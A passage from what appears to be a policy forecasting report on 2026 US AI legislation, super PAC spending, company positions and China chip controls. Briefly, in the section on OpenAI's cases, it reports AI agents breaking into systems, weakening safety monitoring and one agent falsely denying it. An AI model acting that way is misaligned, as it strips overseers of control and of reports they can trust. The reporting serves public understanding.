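Hopes for a bipartisan AI safety bill faded in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

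The House had only four working days left before the election, which explains some of this but not why the senators could not agree on a text. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, described two disputes, as reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). Democrats wanted to make testing before release compulsory, while his bill left it optional. Maria Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive too much power.

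A scare does not settle disputes of this kind, and may make them harder to settle if committed supporters start asking for more. On the day of Thune's interview, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders already wanted a pause before September, so his bill came from an existing supporter of oversight rather than a new one.

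### Who changed position and who spoke louder

Most of the prominent politicians in the September debate already had a record on AI. The table compares that record with what they did that month.

| Politician | Earlier record | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | Sponsored an AI testing bill | Asked for a vote and held a hearing | Louder |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Co-sponsored the same bill | Asked for a vote | Louder |
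| John Thune (R) | Introduced an AI bill in the last Congress | Backed some guardrails with a "light touch" | Louder |
| Ted Cruz (R) | Backed a ban on state AI laws | Promoted Thune's bill on catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| Mike Johnson (R) | Led the House when it passed that ban | Said Congress "may need to do something", then that companies could regulate themselves | None that lasted |
| Donald Trump (R) | Demanded a single federal standard | Called the extinction fears a "hoax" and hosted a voluntary pledge | No new support for a law |

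Cruz is the hardest to classify. His work with Thune on a federal AI bill isn't necessarily a reversal, because a senator can consistently oppose state AI laws and support a federal one. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a federal programme to test advanced AI, on 29 September 2025. In mid-September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on it. They argued that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As Kingdon would expect, the two senators had a proposal ready and used the incidents to argue for it.

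Their leaders did not take it up. Johnson indicated the House would do nothing on AI safety before its recess. Thune preferred his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Hawley then held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stayed close to Trump's position and stressed competition with China, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses about incident reporting, a sign of interest but not a commitment. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris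 Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill making developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents.

Other Republicans broke with the president in September. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his own kill-switch bill on the Senate floor, but Rand Paul blocked it. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). His remark is good evidence that his party had little interest, because he was trying to pass a bill and had reason to exaggerate its support.

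A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection was enough each time, so a forecaster can't infer from either defeat how the other 99 senators would have voted.

Trump's "hoax" posts gave Republican voters and legislators a clear party cue when, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), the alarm was "mostly on the Democratic side". This could have hardened opposition along party lines, but Thune still told Kight that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails.

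Some people on the left were sceptical too. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason their leaders were calling to slow down.

### OpenAI's other cases, Australia and Europe

The Hugging Face break-in was one of many incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

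Most of these events therefore happened months before politicians heard of them, and a developer decided when to publish many of the details. They do not fit Birkland's definition well, because the public, officials and the company did not learn of them at the same time. The timing of the political reaction will probably depend on when an incident is disclosed, not when it happens. The October disclosures came during the election recess, when Congress could do little about them.

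In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher rules. The breach of a public service gave Australian ministers a direct interest in the problem, but so far they have only stated an intention to act.

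European officials did not need a new coalition, because the European Commission had held power over developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in question.

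The difference between Brussels and Washington is a reason to forecast enforcement separately from legislation. After an incident, action under an existing law needs only the support of the officials who enforce it, while a new law in Congress needs the support of a majority, several gatekeepers and usually the president.

### The November outages

In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Office workers lost access to email, and a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The failures were more visible to ordinary Americans than anything OpenAI had disclosed, and they fed conspiracy theories on social media.

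The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Several appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Grantham-Philips and her colleagues do describe an indirect connection to AI, which is that AI tools are finding more security flaws and organisations are hurrying to fix them, which can cause new faults.

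The administration had reasons to play down a connection, since it opposed new AI rules and wanted to calm the public. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) describes its officials trying to do so. But the companies did not report a cyberattack either, and a string of ordinary faults could plausibly explain the outages. News of the Medicare breach came late, so this account may also need correcting later.

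The cause of an incident matters to a coalition because it determines which remedy seems relevant. If a frontier model had attacked the aviation system, supporters of testing or shutdown powers could have argued that their bill would have prevented it. A faulty update better supports the case for backup systems. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), leading Democrats were responding to reports of safety alarms inside AI companies when they demanded new AI restrictions on 25 November.

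Anyone forecasting the effects of "a major AI incident" should therefore decide in advance who has to attribute the incident to AI, and by when. Otherwise one forecaster could count the November outages and another could leave them out.

### Teenagers harmed by chatbots

Two lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, concern teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots. Reason (2025) discusses both in an article on the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin that would make it easier to sue AI companies over harmful products. Hawley introduced his testing bill with Blumenthal in the same week, and the two also sponsored the GUARD Act, which aims to protect children from chatbots.

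Measures about children have since gone further than measures about frontier models. California enacted safeguards for companion chatbots in October 2025. The KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots, passed the House in June 2026 with support from both parties. No bill to oversee frontier developers had reached a House vote by the election recess. Harm to identifiable children therefore seems to have moved legislators in both parties more than break-ins that left no visible victims.

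The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chatbot rules are mild and were part of a larger package with an established coalition behind it. Identifiable victims also did not guarantee success, as with the Kids Online Safety Act. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that on 30 September Cruz blocked a bill from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes.

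States will also regulate frontier developers before there are victims. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their laws before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

A country can pass a law in response to a harm it mostly avoided if its people can see victims elsewhere. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. An American regulator had refused to approve it, so relatively few American children were affected. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill in Congress, which opponents had weakened. Within three months both chambers had unanimously passed a stronger version. Supporters of frontier AI oversight had a bill ready in September 2026, but they could point to no comparable victims in any country.

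### Did the incidents reorder a coalition?

Speeches are weak evidence that an incident has changed a coalition. Better evidence is a sponsor with no earlier record of support, a legislator who reverses a previous vote, or a gatekeeper who lets a blocked measure proceed. The 2022 gun law meets this standard because Republicans who had opposed earlier gun measures voted for it, and their Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, supported it.

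| Evidence of a changed coalition | Record from July to October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New sponsors | Moran joined Lieu's bill, and Murphy joined Hawley's liability bill | A few, though not necessarily new supporters |
| Reversed votes | Leaders scheduled no roll calls on frontier oversight bills | Untested |
| A gatekeeper giving way | Johnson allowed no vote, and Cruz's committee postponed action until after the election | None |

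The incidents mostly made existing supporters act sooner. They may have recruited a few Republicans, but too few to show that the coalition had changed. Some doubt remains because, without roll calls, legislators who had changed their minds could not prove it.

The delayed effects could be larger. Many Democrats told Solender in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they have since won one. Lieu had privately proposed a select committee on AI, and Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had publicly suggested a bipartisan one. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee, and some members worried that it would take work from their own committees. If Baumgartner and Jones are right that it matters who handles an issue, a new committee could matter more than the September speeches.

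Forecasters should not count incidents twice. The base rate of 29 per cent in the previous section already includes attempts that followed Snowden's leaks, the Backpage investigation and the deaths of children whose parents campaigned for new rules. A forecast for 2027 should also include the chance of another incident. Suppose a law has a 20 per cent chance of passing without an incident and a 30 per cent chance with one, and an incident has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The forecast should be 25 per cent. If an incident happens, the forecast should rise by only five points, because it already included the chance of one.

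## Industry money and lobbying

If another incident revives demand for a frontier AI law, AI companies will try to influence who votes on it and what it requires. They can help elect allies, scare opponents into silence, or persuade legislators to change the text.

Electing an ally changes a coalition only if the ally votes differently from whoever would otherwise have held the seat. Voters may not know that the AI industry is involved. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, before the Texas primary in March 2026, a super PAC spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". AI investors and executives had funded the super PAC, but the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Gober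 won the Republican nomination, but his win is not evidence of what his voters think about AI regulation.

An industry that spends millions against one legislator can affect many more seats, because other legislators who oppose it may fear being targeted next. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, said campaign spending is "partly about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

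A company can get a bill's text changed without an election by offering to support the bill, or to stop opposing it, if the sponsors drop a provision it dislikes. The main technology trade group did this with the sex-trafficking law of 2018. But groups that joined the coalition because of that provision may then leave, as civil rights groups did in the 2024 privacy fight.

### Two super PAC networks

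Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules. Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose it, supports stronger safeguards. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

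| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to a related nonprofit), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), AI company employees |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
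| State AI laws | Federal rules should override them | Federal law should override them only if it is strong enough |

Each network has separate arms so that it can appeal to Republicans and Democrats in different terms and keep allies whichever party wins. By late October, pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

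CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic specified that its $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action should pay for educating the public about AI policy, not for elections. That restriction may have little practical effect, because the nonprofit could spend Anthropic's gift on education and other donors' money on campaigns. It gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm in one quarter. Because it does not disclose its donors, outsiders cannot check how much other money Anthropic's gift freed up for campaigns.

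The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both told CNBC they want some guardrails. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, said that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." A strict federal bill that barred states from going further might therefore win support from both networks, while a weak bill that did the same would probably win only Leading the Future's.

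### The races in New York and South Carolina

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan, who cites a tracker run by the technology critic Molly White. Between a quarter and a third of it went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan.

There, Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Bores told *Fortune* (2026) that the race began with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me". Public First spent heavily to help him. Shortly before the vote, Bores (2026) argued in *The Nation* that his victory would show other politicians "that the spending can be withstood".

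On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated its target, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Its money may not have decided the result, since observers expected Lasher to win and he had the benefit of $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

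Published totals for the race range from under $10 million to $27 million.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $5.5M | $4.2M | $9.7M | Four super PACs, up to early June |
| Sledge | about $13M | about $8M | $21.3M | The two networks only |
| Stan | about $15M | $8.1M | about $23M | The two networks only |
| Rogelberg | $19M | $8M | $27M | All AI safety groups, and Leading the Future |

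Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives the lowest total because it predates the heaviest spending. The three later counts, including the one in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), match on spending against Bores but differ on spending for him. Rogelberg's figure includes groups outside the two networks. One of these groups, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

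The known spending of these other groups explains only part of the gap, and duplicate entries might explain some of the rest. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists six payments of exactly $294,142 for digital advertising supporting Bores, all within three days. These could be separate purchases or the same purchases reported more than once, and a tracker that removed suspected duplicates would get a lower total. A reasonable estimate for the two networks alone is $21 million to $23 million.

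In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, by Stan's count. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

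Graham's defeat is weak evidence of a backlash against AI money. White found that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. In all nine, that side was Republican, so a good year for Democrats could explain the losses on its own. The super PACs had also mostly avoided close contests in November. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone into contested general election races.

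### Fairshake's 92 per cent

Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, used to be Fairshake's chief spokesman. After the 2026 election, Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates Fairshake's races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite. In competitive races it won 10 of 18, or 56 per cent, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. White counts one fewer race than Fairshake does.

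The high overall rate mostly reflects how many safe races Fairshake entered. If it had won the same 10 of 18 competitive races but entered only 18 safe ones, its rate would have been 28 out of 36, or 78 per cent. Leading the Future's record is easy to misread in the same way. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, but that figure does not show how many needed its help.

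Fairshake's record of 10 wins in 18 is not enough to establish whether its money worked. That 56 per cent win rate would be respectable if its candidates had averaged a 40 per cent chance before it spent anything, but poor if they had averaged 60 per cent. To judge the effect, a forecaster would need odds from before the spending was announced.

### Access and deterrence

The industry responds that it also spends money to build relationships. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network's funds would help create "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A legislator in a safe seat may stay for decades and eventually chair a committee, so early support could buy access to someone who helps decide which bills advance. White, who is much less sympathetic, agrees that such donors are trying to buy or reward loyalty.

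Access is hard to measure because donor networks choose people who already agree with them. A recipient who votes for preemption may have favoured it all along. Better evidence would be that recipients changed their positions after the spending while similar legislators who got no help did not.

Deterrence is even harder to detect, because its main effect would be bills that nobody introduced. The politicians who keep speaking out are the ones it failed to deter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, then attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. His case and Lasher's are good evidence that supporting AI rules need not end a career, but they are no guide to how many others kept quiet.

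Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But far more money was spent for Bores than against him, so his rise does not show that the attacks backfired.

The threat is also much greater for a bill's main sponsor than for an ordinary supporter. Suppose an attack raises a legislator's chance of losing a primary by 20 percentage points, and the network attacks one supporter in fifty. The average supporter's risk rises by 0.4 points, while a sponsor who is certain to be the target faces the full 20. Deterrence should therefore be easier to see in who agrees to lead a bill than in how members vote on it.

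Crypto legislation offers a partial test, because Fairshake spent heavily in the 2024 elections and Congress voted on the industry's bills both before and after them. Two of the three bills in the table set rules for crypto markets, and the third regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar.

| Bill | House vote | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|
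| Crypto market rules, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 |
| Crypto market rules, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 |
| Stablecoin rules, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 |

The stablecoin bill became law in July 2025, and CNBC presents it as a result of Fairshake's strategy. Yet Democratic support for crypto market rules rose by only seven votes between the bill voted on before the election and the one voted on after it. This comparison is imperfect because the two bills were not identical, and some members may have felt threatened before the first vote, since Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against a Democratic Senate candidate in California in March 2024.

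In 2024 Fairshake also helped defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for crypto. He would have lost the chair even if he had been reelected, because Republicans won enough other seats to control the Senate. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White expects his victory to make legislators less afraid of Fairshake. If she is right, some Democrats who supported crypto bills in 2025 should become harder to win over in 2027, although a change in Trump's popularity or in the bills themselves could have the same effect.

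Fairshake's success may not transfer to AI. The crypto industry wanted Congress to pass a law giving its products legal standing, and Trump wanted one too. AI companies are divided over what they want, and those that oppose an oversight bill need only one gatekeeper to stop it.

### Company positions on three state laws

The industry's divisions go beyond the two networks. Meta has funded its own super PACs in Texas and California, and Nvidia opposes the limits on chip exports that Anthropic supports. Employees do not always agree with their leaders. Transformer recorded 21 contributions, worth $57,500, from OpenAI employees to Bores while OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against him.

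Three state bills give a better record of what the companies accept.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Google and Meta objected, and Elon Musk supported it |
| California's SB 53 (2025, law) | Endorsed three weeks before signing | Asked for consistency with federal and European rules, then welcomed the law | Technology trade groups opposed |
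| New York's RAISE Act (2025, law) | A co-founder criticised the legislature's version, and the company supported the final deal | Supported the final deal | Leading the Future backed the final law but opposed Bores |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Anthropic first objected that the state could sue before any harm had occurred. After the sponsor, Scott Wiener, narrowed that power, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, urged Newsom to sign the bill.

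SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and focused on disclosure and incident reporting, so Anthropic's firmer support was for a milder bill. OpenAI's change is harder to interpret because it welcomed the law after the governor had signed it, when it had little to lose by doing so.

In New York, the companies and their allies won concessions on the state's AI law before supporting it. Governor Kathy Hochul, whom the industry had lobbied, got legislators to weaken the reporting duties and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. CNBC reports that Leading the Future then supported the amended law but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

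A forecaster who recorded Leading the Future as "against the RAISE Act" would therefore have been wrong about its position on the final law, while recording it as "for the RAISE Act" would have left the attack on Bores unexplained. The industry gained more from the New York concessions than from the campaign against Bores, because the concessions changed a law and the campaign only replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

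Spending on elections may be a reaction to lobbying on state bills. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not tried to advance state laws. Another victory for a company that favours regulation could prompt its rivals to spend more.

### Calls to slow down, and a leaked bill

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the industry. In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which means using AI to build better AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call.

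The leaders' agreement on the September call was broad because the call itself was broad. In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the September call but not these proposals, so a forecaster should not count them as supporters of each one.

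A bill that Anthropic drafted privately had already raised doubts about how far its public position went. On 16 October Politico published the confidential text, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's version would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws.

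The largest difference was over the power to block a model. Anthropic's June proposal covered models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but the leaked draft would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Test results might be enough to show a significant risk, but an imminent one could be almost impossible to prove before release.

Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". A company may also circulate a modest draft because it thinks nothing stronger can pass. Whatever the reason, safety groups that had treated Anthropic as an ally opposed its draft within days, which suggests that their alliance depends on details the company has not yet settled.

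### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator or rule serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler wrote the classic account of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors.

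Suppose compliance with an AI law costs $20 million a year for any developer. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. The large company might support the law because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

The capture argument fits some measures better than others. California's strictest duties under SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they put little burden on start-ups. The argument would apply more strongly to a licensing system that covered every developer. Capture also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's president and investors funded a campaign against strict rules, if such rules would protect OpenAI from new competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz have a more obvious reason to object, because their firm invests in many smaller companies.

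Sacks is a venture capitalist, and light regulation can serve private interests as easily as strict regulation can. A federal law that replaced state rules with few requirements of its own would also give companies what they want. The useful evidence of whom a law serves is in its text, such as whether it lets a developer choose its own evaluator and whether it exempts smaller companies.

A coalition can be real even if one of its supporters is self-interested. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both favoured laws closing bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. Anthropic and a safety charity could likewise support the same audit rule for different reasons.

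The accusation, which resembles Thomas Massie's earlier complaint about Amodei, can lose a bill votes whether or not it is true. Some populists may want stricter rules than Anthropic does and still reject a bill because Anthropic helped draft it. A company's endorsement should therefore raise the forecast of support among legislators who worry about harming the industry, and possibly lower it among those who dislike the industry.

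### The 2023 reversal by France, Germany and Italy

European governments also changed their positions on AI rules, without American-style campaign spending. In December 2022 France, Germany and Italy accepted the member states' common position, which allowed some duties on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament voted for stronger duties in June 2023, and by late October negotiators seemed close to agreeing on special rules for the most powerful models.

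In November the three governments objected to binding rules for the models themselves, and the talks stalled. The governments proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to focus on how people used AI.

Two young companies had an interest in this change. Mistral, a French developer founded that April, argued publicly for regulating applications instead of models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The other company was Aleph Alpha, which the German government hoped would become a European competitor to OpenAI. Euractiv reported in November 2023 that pressure from the two companies was behind the French and German positions. American companies had also lobbied. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the law.

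The timing and the personal connections make company influence likely, but nobody has shown how much it mattered. Ministers also had their own reasons to worry about falling behind the United States. Italy's position is hard to explain by lobbying alone, because Italy took the same position without a developer as prominent as Mistral.

The reversal did not last, as Parliament refused to drop binding rules. With European elections approaching in June 2024, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The deal set basic duties for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. All three governments voted for it in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some members of Parliament who had heard the company defended as Europe's independent alternative to American technology.

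## Competition with China as an argument on both sides

In 2023 French and German ministers worried about falling behind the United States in AI. American politicians worry about falling behind China, and few in Congress dispute that this would be dangerous. But that fear can be a reason to leave AI companies alone, restrict what their suppliers sell, regulate the companies more strictly, or negotiate with Beijing.

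### Four arguments from one premise

Opponents of domestic oversight argue that the country with the best AI will gain economic and military power. They say safety rules delay American companies but don't bind Chinese ones, so every delay helps China catch up. They conclude that Congress should regulate lightly or not at all. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, attributes this view to Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks. The argument is much stronger against a pause than against incident reporting, which takes staff time but need not delay a model.

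Supporters of export controls argue that Chinese AI developers will progress more slowly if they cannot buy the best chips and chipmaking machines. The best models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that chip factories depend on. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in it. Republican senators Jim Banks and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer want stricter controls. Chipmakers and their trade groups have replied that controls let foreign competitors take the market.

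A third argument is that export controls could give the United States time for oversight. Dario Amodei made it in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He accepted that China would "jump ahead" if the United States slowed down alone. But export controls could widen the American lead, and the country could use part of that lead to work on safety, perhaps six months of a two-year lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September 2026 essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has also called for an AI pause and a chip ban.

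The lead is now much shorter than in Amodei's example. In July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot, a Chinese company, as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, on 3 December, Moonshot's newest model was about three months behind the best public American ones. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November plan would use up at least two-thirds of that lead. The true lead may be longer, because American companies have unreleased models. But if each generation of models brought another wait, the United States could keep its lead under such oversight only if export controls delayed China by at least as long.

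The fourth argument is for an agreement with China. Suppose each government would most like to race while the other slows down, would least like to slow down alone, and would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither will slow down without an agreement it can check and enforce. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to limits that bind both countries.

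Salib's plan could divide the supporters of export controls, because a threat works only if the United States is willing to withdraw it. Schumer has already accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". If a president offered China chips in return for a safety agreement, many of the senators who now favour strict controls would probably object.

The shared premise has critics too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

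### The coalition for chip controls

Chip controls have attracted larger cross-party majorities than any measure to oversee frontier developers. The table lists the main bills of 2025 and 2026. Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia chips more advanced than the H200, the best chip China can currently buy under licence.

| Bill | Main effect | Leading sponsors | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get advanced chips before Chinese ones | Banks (R), Warren (D) | In the defence bill that the Senate passed 77–20 in October 2025, but not in the final law |
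| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls also cover renting chips over the internet | Mike Lawler (R) | House, 369–22, January 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months, and Congress gets 30 days to block other licences | Banks (R), Brian Mast (R) | House committee, 42–2, January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters must track where advanced chips go | Cotton (R) | House committee, 42–0, March 2026 |
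| MATCH Act | Allies get 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Pete Ricketts (R), Jim Risch (R), Schumer (D), Andy Kim (D) | Part of the defence bill talks |

The Senate's 77 votes were for a whole defence bill, so they are weak evidence of support for the GAIN AI Act. The House votes are better evidence, although the 42–0 committee vote suggests that leaders had settled most disputes beforehand.

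These votes should not raise a forecast for safety audits by much. Banks, Cotton and Ricketts lead the chip bills, while Republican sponsors of frontier oversight bills include Josh Hawley, John Thune and Nathaniel Moran. A security-minded Republican can vote to restrict sales to a foreign rival without creating a regulator for American developers. States don't set export policy, so the dispute over preemption never arises. The chip bills also go mainly to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs instead of the commerce committees, where the AI safety talks stalled.

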